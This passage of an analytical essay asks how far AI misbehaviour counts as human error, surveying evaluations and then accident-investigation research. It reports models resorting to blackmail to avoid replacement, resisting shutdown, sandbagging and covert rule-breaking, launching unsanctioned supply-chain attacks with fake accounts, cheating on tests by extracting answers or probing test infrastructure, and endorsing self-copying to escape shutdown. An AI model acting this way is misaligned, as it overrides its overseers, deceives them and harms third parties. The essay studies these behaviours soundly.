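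This is better evidence of disobedience than the shutdown tests. In the maths test, a model could not follow both instructions to the end, and it may have been unclear which to drop. A ban on using someone's private life as leverage is much less ambiguous. The model could not reach its goal without breaking the ban, and it sometimes did so.

Anthropic reported that most models still resorted to blackmail when their instructions stated no goal and their replacement would have the same priorities, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on the DeepMind post. Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the description of their replacement. Anthropic suspected that a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up all contributed, but could not say how much each did.

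The scenario is artificial. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately left the models few alternatives and placed the important facts close together, which may have hinted to the models that they were expected to use them. When Claude Opus 4 wrote that the situation was real, it chose blackmail in 55.1% of cases, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. Because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, the comparison does not prove that believing the scene was real caused the blackmail. It is evidence against the idea that the models were simply playing along with what they knew to be a story.

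### Training a model not to hide what it does

In these experiments, models received their instructions in the text that came with the task. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI tried to teach a rule through training instead. Their *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) is about covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. In one scenario, a model took a chemistry test after finding out from a document that the company would not release any model that scored too well. OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

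The researchers wrote a short set of principles that forbade covert action and deception and required the model to raise conflicts openly with people. They trained o3 and o4-mini to recall these principles and reason about them before acting. They then tested both models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, chosen to be unlike the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

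That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, a large effect for a single kind of training, but o3 still acted covertly in about one of every 250 runs of this sort. The remaining failures are hard to attribute to a vague instruction, because the researchers wrote the principles specifically to address this behaviour and trained the models to apply them.

The models may also have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. Their reasoning often mentioned that they might be being tested. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, the models took covert actions less often in runs they treated as tests and more often in runs they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement would disappear in ordinary use.

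The DeepMind study showed the opposite effect. A model that suspected a test was more likely to tamper with the shutdown, because it took the tampering to be the point of the exercise. Whether suspicion makes a model behave better or worse seems to depend on what it thinks the test is for, so no simple correction would turn a rate from an experiment into a rate for real use.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

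The models in these studies were already old by the autumn of 2026. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results for a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's public release, AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside its scope when instructed only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. A later section describes several similar real incidents from that year.

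AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole exercise, including outside people and websites, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. It also switched off the classifiers, separate programs meant to detect and block harmful cyber activity. The results therefore show what the model attempts when nothing stops it, and ordinary customers would not have the same version.

AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

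AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the exercise to named local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated targets on the internet. The 29.2% figure comes from the earlier runs, where the limit was less explicit, so someone who believes that bad instructions cause most failures can fairly object to using it as a measure of disobedience. The attacks that continued after the rewording, though fewer, are harder to explain by bad instructions.

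Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was associated with fewer breaches in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it is a much weaker safeguard when nobody is there to answer. A company that replaces a supervisor with an automatic message has made a human error in the narrow sense, but a careful employee would not have taken the same message as permission to commit a crime.

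OpenAI reported very different results for Astra. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures, which show that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings of simulated attacks, although the system card included them.

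Both sets of results can be right, because they come from different tests. A model might keep to a clearly stated target almost perfectly and still go too far when the exercise is hard and the limit is less explicit. Ability also affects the comparison, because a weaker model's failed attacks don't count towards the share of completed attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But AISI also found that Astra was more likely to carry out unsanctioned attack activities in general, so ability is probably not the whole explanation.

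The disagreement at least shows that a rate of zero in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. In the same month, the same model had no breaches in one test, while nearly three in ten of its runs in another ended in an attack.

### The objection from contrived scenes

All of this research depends on invented scenarios and on descriptions of what models were trying to do in them. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise both. They compare studies of AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that people did not intend, to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky seemed to be producing sentences until Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who led the project, reviewed the recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly imitating and responding to his teachers.

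Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory to test. They think AI researchers risk making the same mistakes. The critics work at AISI, which later ran the Astra tests, and they want the research to continue with better methods.

Anthropic's account of its blackmail study shows why researchers worry about anthropomorphic language. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, in its appendix, Anthropic's statement that the harmful behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". But in the same post, Anthropic allowed that faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion of the set-up might explain some of the blackmail. This more cautious statement fits the evidence better. Anthropic also said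 at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

Much of the evidence about obedience still holds without this language about what models want. An experimenter can count how often a model sent a threatening email after being told not to, without deciding whether it wanted anything. Motive matters more when people try to predict what the model will do elsewhere, and the DeepMind study is a good example of how critics want such claims tested. It started from a claim about survival, derived a prediction from it, and changed one condition at a time until the claim no longer seemed necessary to explain the results.

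The objection that these scenarios are artificial is harder to answer, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may reasonably think its actions cannot hurt anyone. AISI says this is the main limitation of its Astra results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a belief explains a model's harmful actions. They built a simulation of an AISI exercise from July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to carry out a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

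The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that editing the summary to say the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the attack rate.

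The targets in the rebuilt exercise really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was true even though its reasons were bad. But in July the model had acted on the same conclusion when it was false. According to the newspaper, Mythos 5 never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real, which one would expect it to do sometimes if it were merely confused. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, though Summerfield and colleagues might question the term.

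Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that researchers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. This recommendation is persuasive for tests that closely copy a real incident, but less so for the blackmail scenario, which was not based on a real case.

### Clearer wording, and how often any of this happens

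Clearer instructions reduced deviation in every experiment that tried them, often by a lot. A single sentence cut Grok 4's resistance from 67% to 2%, and two or three sentences cut Gemini's non-compliance from 16% to no observed cases. This is good evidence that better instructions would prevent many failures. But clear instructions were not always enough, since blackmail continued after an express ban and attacks continued after AISI had listed what was in scope.

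Unlike most users, the researchers also knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent, could watch it happen hundreds of times, and could rewrite the instruction until it stopped. Rajamanoharan and Nanda call their clarification a sticking plaster. It dealt with one problem in one environment, and they do not claim it would stop a model from behaving in other unexpected ways.

None of these rates says how often the behaviour occurs in real use. For any one kind of situation, the share of all tasks that end in a deviation is

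f × d,

where f is the share of tasks in which the situation arises and d is how often the model deviates when it does. The experiments estimate d, for a situation that the researchers chose because they expected trouble. They do not estimate f. If one task in 10,000 put an unprotected Astra in a position like the one AISI simulated, and it behaved as it did there, about three tasks in 100,000 would end in an attack. If one task in 100 did, the figure would be about three in 1,000. With the classifiers switched on, both figures should be lower, by an amount that a test with the classifiers off cannot reveal.

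## Experiments on inventiveness and on models that claim to be conscious

GPT-6 Astra was more capable than earlier OpenAI models and more likely to attack targets outside its exercise. One new model is poor evidence that greater ability leads to more disobedience, because a developer changes many things between models. AISI had published a broader comparison two months earlier.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

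AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In each task, a model had to break into a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's defined scope, or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, to reach the flag by a shortcut. Without being prompted to cheat, some models searched the internet for the solution, attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer.

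All five did so in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 is 67 of 475 runs, so chance could move it by about three percentage points either way. If the other models had roughly as many runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models may be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

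This is only indirect evidence about inventiveness, because capability is a rough stand-in for the ability to find solutions nobody foresaw, and all five models were strong. AISI used another AI model to spot the cheating and treats the rates as lower bounds, since that model may have missed some cases. If cleverer models cheat in ways that are harder to spot, their true rates could be higher than those in the table.

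Still, a flat rate is compatible with inventiveness creating more opportunities to cheat. Suppose a system considers k routes to its goal, and each has a chance q of being a forbidden route that works. If the system finds at least one such route, it uses it with probability u. It then cheats with probability

u × [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ].

If q is 1%, a system that considers ten routes will find a forbidden one about 10% of the time, and a system that considers 100 will find one about 63% of the time. But if the more inventive system takes the forbidden routes it finds only 15% of the time, it will cheat no more often than a less inventive system that always takes them. Developers can therefore offset greater inventiveness with better training, though they have to keep improving the training as systems get better at searching.

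Cheating could also do more harm over time even if its rate stays constant. AISI warns that more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. In one task made impossible by a set-up mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. AISI says this could have worked if the infrastructure had been less secure.

AISI's use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding. But misunderstanding does not explain every case, because models sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for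 87% of its cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning gave no sign of it in 40% of cases.

### One model, three measurements

Cheating affects how well a test measures ability, as METR found in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

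METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on what it did with such attempts:

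| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

To see how the gap can get so large, suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats in six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out. The time horizon depends heavily on these long tasks, because they determine where the model's success rate falls below one half.

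METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the general trend in AI. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

When METR excluded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data for several long tasks, because the model had cheated on every attempt. This is what we would expect from the formula for shortcuts in an earlier section, since a shortcut helps most where honest work is least likely to succeed. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so the people who wrote them may be partly responsible.

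METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a future model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

### The same search, welcome and unwelcome

AISI's tasks require a model to hack, but only within limits. To find a flag, it may have to take apart a program without seeing the source code or exploit a flaw that the program's makers missed. The same skills would help it get the flag out of the test software. A company that uses a model to find security flaws will want it to try routes nobody has thought of, but only on the systems the company has named. The model can't tell whether people have permitted a route just from whether the route works.

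The founder of an art website defended AI in Electronic Specifier's *AI hasn’t gone rogue. It found the game we actually built*. At school he entered a contest in which small robots tried to push each other out of a ring. The starter code sent both robots towards opposite edges before they turned to fight. After checking that he didn't have to use it, he programmed his robot to turn at once and push its opponent out from behind, and it never lost. He compares this to an OpenAI agent that was supposed to win a boat race but was rewarded for hitting targets. The agent circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and although it crashed and caught fire, it scored more than it would have by finishing the course.

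He concludes that people confuse instructions with constraints, and that a machine's apparent initiative comes from whoever chose its objective and its access. This explains the boat well, since it broke no rule. It fits AISI's study less well, because some of the models' shortcuts broke explicit rules, and the schoolboy had asked first. He is right that a prompt can't block actions as a firewall can, and a company that relies on prompts to protect its systems may be making a mistake. But a model that ignores a clear rule has still disobeyed it, whether or not someone should also have restricted its access.

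### Wrong goals or no steady goal

A model that cheats to find a flag is at least trying to find the flag. Many AI failures look much less purposeful. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail on long, hard tasks because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because their behaviour is inconsistent. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

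error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much the results differ from run to run. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose three purchasing agents are each told to order 100 boxes of gloves, and each does the task four times:

| Agent | Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
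|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 100, 100, 120, 120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Agents A and B have the same error, but A behaves as if its target were 110, while B misses the right target at random. Averaging several orders would reduce B's error but not A's.

The researchers used versions of this calculation suited to multiple-choice questions and software tests. They studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all of them old by the autumn of 2026. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. This suggests that the pattern is not only due to harder questions usually needing more reasoning.

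Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. Incoherence here is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while a model's behaviour becomes less random. For example, if bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics quickly objected. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that their paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

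The measure's treatment of occasional cheating supports the critics. If a model cheats with probability p on a task where it should never cheat, its bias is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The total error is then p, and the incoherent share is 1 − p. The measure therefore classes rare misconduct as mostly incoherent, even if each instance is purposeful. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 12.6% chance of cheating on every AISI task, about 87% of this error would count as incoherence. If it always cheated on 12.6% of the tasks and never on the rest, none of the error would.

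Most of the errors in the study were wrong answers or faulty code, which are failures of ability more than disobedience. The results are evidence against attributing every AI failure to a hidden will, but they provide little evidence about how a model behaves when an instruction obstructs its task.

Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts. The first is the difference between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the difference between what its training rewarded and what people wanted. They believe their tasks had little of the second. They worry that when people have specified a goal badly, the second part will come to dominate as models get better at everything else. A more capable system would then make fewer mistakes of its own, and a larger share of its failures would come from the goal people gave it.

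### Training a model to say that it is conscious

Researchers can compare more and less capable models, but they have no way to make one version of a model sentient and another not. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that the direct question of whether AI can be conscious is currently intractable, partly because scientists have no generally accepted theory of consciousness. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, still tried to weigh the evidence and found that it counted against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively.

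Researchers can change what a model says about itself. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which normally denies having feelings. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 600 short questions and answers in which it said it was conscious and had emotions but was still an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that did not appear in this training.

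The fine-tuned model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, which the original had not done. Its responses were also negative about having its reasoning monitored, and favoured more autonomy, a lasting memory and moral consideration for AI systems. Its responses showed no clear change on having a physical body or on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. As a control, the researchers trained another copy to say that it was running on a toaster, which had no significant effect on the preferences it expressed. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less.

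The change in behaviour was much smaller. When a simulated user invited the model to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes openly added clauses to protect the systems' privacy. Chua and colleagues never saw the models sabotage a task. The models stayed helpful even when they said a task conflicted with their preferences, and they acted on those preferences only when explicitly prompted to. In one of ten prompt settings, though, a model sometimes talked about wanting unlimited autonomy, which it said it would use to keep helping people.

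Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested what the models said, and that their training differed from the methods companies use. A commenter on their post also questioned the statistics, because the researchers had not repeated the automated conversations enough times to measure how much the results varied by chance.

Another commenter suggested that the preferences were not new. He asked the original GPT-4.1 what would be good or bad for a "conscious AI", and it rated permanent deletion at −4 and always having to defer to humans at −3. Its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the shifts in the experiment. This was a quick check with a single prompt, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 had already learned ideas about how people should treat a conscious machine, probably from human writing, and that the fine-tuning led it to apply them to itself. Chua and colleagues also found that telling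 GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted its preferences more than the fine-tuning did.

In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) tested whether such training affects ordinary instruction-following. They rewarded five small models for giving human-like answers to questions such as "Do you fear death?", and rewarded copies of those models for machine-like answers. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, the smallest human-like model scored 1.66 percentage points below its machine-like counterpart. For the other four, the difference was under 0.3 points and well within the variation between training runs. The researchers did not compare the trained models with the originals, so both kinds could have got worse at following instructions. IFEval also does not test whether a model will do something it claims not to want to do.

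*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* reports a more worrying result, from a model trained on invented documents to believe that some AI systems of 2027 count as moral persons. In a scenario about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying itself to survive a shutdown. In scenarios that raised conflicts between humans and AI less directly, it behaved much like the original model. Although endorsing an escape is different from attempting one, a developer would have good reason not to ignore the endorsement.

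### Saying, feeling and doing

If training makes a model claim to be conscious whether or not it is, the claim is no evidence either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that GPT-4.1 is conscious, and that after the fine-tuning it would claim to be conscious 95% of the time whether or not it is. When it makes that claim, they should still think the chance is 5%. The same reasoning applies to a model trained to deny being conscious.

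Other experiments confirm how easily these reports change. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) found that models from three companies reliably reported experiences when told to focus on their own processing, but almost always denied them in control conditions. The researchers also adjusted patterns inside a Llama model that were associated with deception and role-play. The model said it was conscious in 96% of runs when they suppressed these patterns, and in 16% when they strengthened them. This counts against the view that such claims are just role-play, but it does not show that they are true, because the model could have learned from human writing that honest speakers say they are conscious.

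A stated preference is also weak evidence that a model will disobey. A nurse may say she hates night shifts and still turn up for every one. Chua and colleagues' models likewise stated preferences but mostly did as they were asked. In Palisade's shutdown tests, by contrast, models resisted although nobody had trained them to claim feelings.

None of this rules out a connection in harder cases. A model that says it wants to survive might act on that wish if it had the means and its task depended on staying on. One way to test this would be to give Chua and colleagues' models the shutdown requests that Biyani and colleagues used, and compare their responses with those of the original GPT-4.1.

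## What counts as human error in an accident

People who investigate real accidents usually have to decide who was at fault, whereas an experimenter can count how often a model breaks an instruction without assigning fault. Investigators have argued for decades about how much the phrase "human error" explains.

### Slips and faults laid down earlier

During the Second World War, pilots of some American bombers kept raising the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The air force blamed pilot error. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and felt the same. He fixed a small wheel to one and a wedge to the other, and pilots almost entirely stopped confusing them.

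James Reason, a British psychologist, gave the best-known account of such cases in *Human Error* (1990). He would have called the pilot's wrong movement an active failure, an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the danger. He placed such people at the "sharp end" of a system. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* includes doctors, nurses and pilots in this group. Managers, administrators and regulators are at the "blunt end", and their bad decisions are latent failures. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* also counts flawed technology as a latent failure. The identical controls were a latent failure that designers had built into the aircraft long before the pilot used them.

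Reason divided unsafe acts into several types. In a slip, someone has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, as the bomber pilots did. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, the plan is wrong, and in a violation they knowingly break a rule. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* found that some errors fitted more than one of these types and that most had several contributing conditions, such as the working environment or the healthcare team.

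In Reason's "Swiss cheese" picture, an organisation's safeguards are slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Suppose a factory has three safeguards that each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent. All three then fail together one time in a million. If managers cut maintenance so that each safeguard fails one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Accidents become a thousand times more likely, although the staff on the factory floor work exactly as before.

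Investigators' findings depend partly on the accident model they use. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* contrasts Reason's model with the Domino model of the 1930s, in which four of the five dominoes mostly concern the person at the scene. An investigator using the Domino model would probably have agreed with the air force about its pilots.

### Accidents without a gross mistake

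The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will produce accidents even if nobody makes a gross mistake. His main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because of an indicator light, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Other instruments suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

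Perrow thought two features made such accidents inevitable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways people did not foresee and cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

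Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, objected that Three Mile Island was a poor example of Perrow's argument. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Better management could have prevented the accident, so the argument is strongest for accidents that had no such warning.

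Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents happen when a system fails to keep its behaviour within safe limits, which can occur even if no part breaks. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the landing legs shook when they unfolded, and the software registered this as contact with the ground and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified. Leveson argues that investigators should ask which limit the system failed to keep, who or what was supposed to enforce it, and what information the enforcer lacked.

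David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who also study safety in complex systems, complain that many inquiries stop as soon as they find a human error. In *Behind Human Error*, they and several colleagues argue that an inquiry should start there, by asking why the action made sense to the person at the time. They warn that people who know the outcome overestimate how easy it was to foresee. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 with an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told a particular outcome judged it more likely than did readers who were told none, even when that outcome was false.

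Investigators who keep asking why can trace an accident back indefinitely, from the pilot to the designer and then to whoever set the designer's budget. Reason himself wrote in 1997 that the search for causes remote from the accident may have gone too far. Such a search can also excuse people who were plainly careless. Investigators therefore need a definition of human error that covers only some of the people in the causal chain.

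### Do drivers cause 94% of crashes?

People who promote road safety or self-driving cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from a survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between July 2005 and December 2007, its researchers went to the scenes of more than 5,000 crashes, often before the police had cleared them. They talked to drivers and witnesses and examined the physical evidence. According to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), they recorded at least 600 pieces of information about each crash.

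NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) describes a study in which, for each crash, researchers recorded what the vehicle was doing beforehand, the event that led to the first impact, the immediate reason for that event, and other factors that made a crash more likely. They called the immediate reason the "critical reason" and normally chose only one per crash. It was a driver's error in an estimated 94% of crashes, a vehicle fault in 2%, the road or weather in another 2%, and unknown in the remaining 2%.

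The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain. NHTSA wrote that it was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. A driver might glance at a screen, notice too late a bend that has lost its warning sign, and skid off the road on worn tyres. If the crash would not have happened without all three, each was a cause. In 100 such crashes, the driver's inattention, the missing sign and the worn tyres would each be a cause of all 100. A researcher who had to choose one critical reason might choose inattention every time, and the sign and tyres would then not be counted in any of them.

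The survey may also have missed faults inside vehicles, because NHTSA's researchers did not inspect the vehicles in detail. The vehicle faults they recorded were mostly easy to see from outside, such as problems with tyres or brakes. A man nevertheless cited the 94% figure in testimony to Maine's legislature to argue that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer. He attached the agency's own note, which contains the warning about causes. Streetsblog USA (2020) complained that organisations kept making the same mistake.

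Even when a driver made the last error, changing the car may be the best remedy. NHTSA collected the data partly to help engineers develop technology such as lane-departure warnings. But replacing the driver would not prevent every crash in the 94%. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 2020 that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of the crashes in the same survey if the cars' only advantages were seeing better and never being drunk, drowsy or otherwise incapacitated.

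The percentage of AI failures attributed to human error also depends on whether the person sorting the cases can name several causes or only one. Tang and colleagues allowed several labels for each failed coding session, so the agent may also have been at fault in the sessions they labelled as having underspecified instructions.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to get the blame, even if they had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

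A death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed risk and supervised its operators, and found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been careless, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a system in which she seldom had to intervene.

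In an accident involving an AI agent, the nearest person is usually the user who typed the request or approved each step. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that a record might show 47 approvals from the user but not what the approved steps were leading to. That user made the last human decision before the harm, but may have had no way to predict it.

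### The people behind an AI failure

At least four groups of people can contribute to an AI failure, and each can make different mistakes:

- **Users** give the instruction and often the access. They may ask for the wrong thing, or let an agent change files it only needs to read.
- **Designers of a task or test** decide what counts as success, what tools the system gets and what is out of bounds. They may set an impossible task or leave the answers where the system can reach them.
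- **Those who train the model** choose the data and the reward. They may reward a habit they did not want, as people who rate answers do when they prefer agreeable answers to correct ones.
- **The organisation that runs the system** decides whether it is ready, who watches it and how they can stop it. It may release a model despite warning signs, or leave it unattended.

One company can play several of these parts, as OpenAI does when it tests its own models.

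In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a way to investigate such failures, based partly on a scheme from aviation. They look for system factors, such as training; contextual factors, such as a web page with a malicious instruction hidden in it; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The agent's cognitive error comes last, like the bomber pilot's slip, and they trace it back to the system and contextual factors. Investigators need activity logs and the agent's written reasoning, which companies rarely make public.

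Ezell and colleagues describe two cases that differ greatly in where the blame lies. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that a change to Grok's standing instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change was an identifiable act by a person, and ordinary checks would probably have caught it.

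A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update included several changes that each looked beneficial but together may have caused the problem. This is much closer to the kind of accident Perrow described, and even OpenAI found the cause hard to identify. The decision to release the update is easier to criticise, because OpenAI later admitted that some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

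### Two senses of "human error"

In the narrow sense, human error is an identifiable mistake by a user, operator or test designer that competent practice would have avoided. The same standard can also apply to the people who train a model or decide to release it. In the wide sense, human error is any failure of something people made, including effects of training that nobody knew how to prevent.

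Writers often move from the narrow sense to the wide one without saying so. In *When AI ‘Goes Rogue,’ Who Is Accountable?*, the lawyer Douglas Wood describes the agent that broke into Hugging Face as perfectly obedient to a flawed objective that its designers "failed to anticipate". He concludes that this was human error, but also says it may be too early to call OpenAI negligent. If so, it is also too early to call the break-in human error in the narrow sense, because we don't yet know whether competent people would have prevented it.

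In a broad sense, all dangerous AI behaviour is human error, because people make every AI system. Every bridge collapse is human error in the same sense. This would be true whether AI systems followed every instruction or ignored them all, so it isn't evidence about how well they follow instructions. It also doesn't help engineers decide what to fix.

Two tests can help to separate the cases:

1. Would a competent person with the knowledge of the time have avoided it?
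2. Would the harm still have occurred if the system had kept to its instruction?

The first test is close to the legal standard for negligence that Wood quotes, which compares what someone did with what a reasonably prudent person would have done in a similar situation. The second asks whether the system's deviation was necessary for the harm. Their answers can combine in four ways, as these invented examples show:

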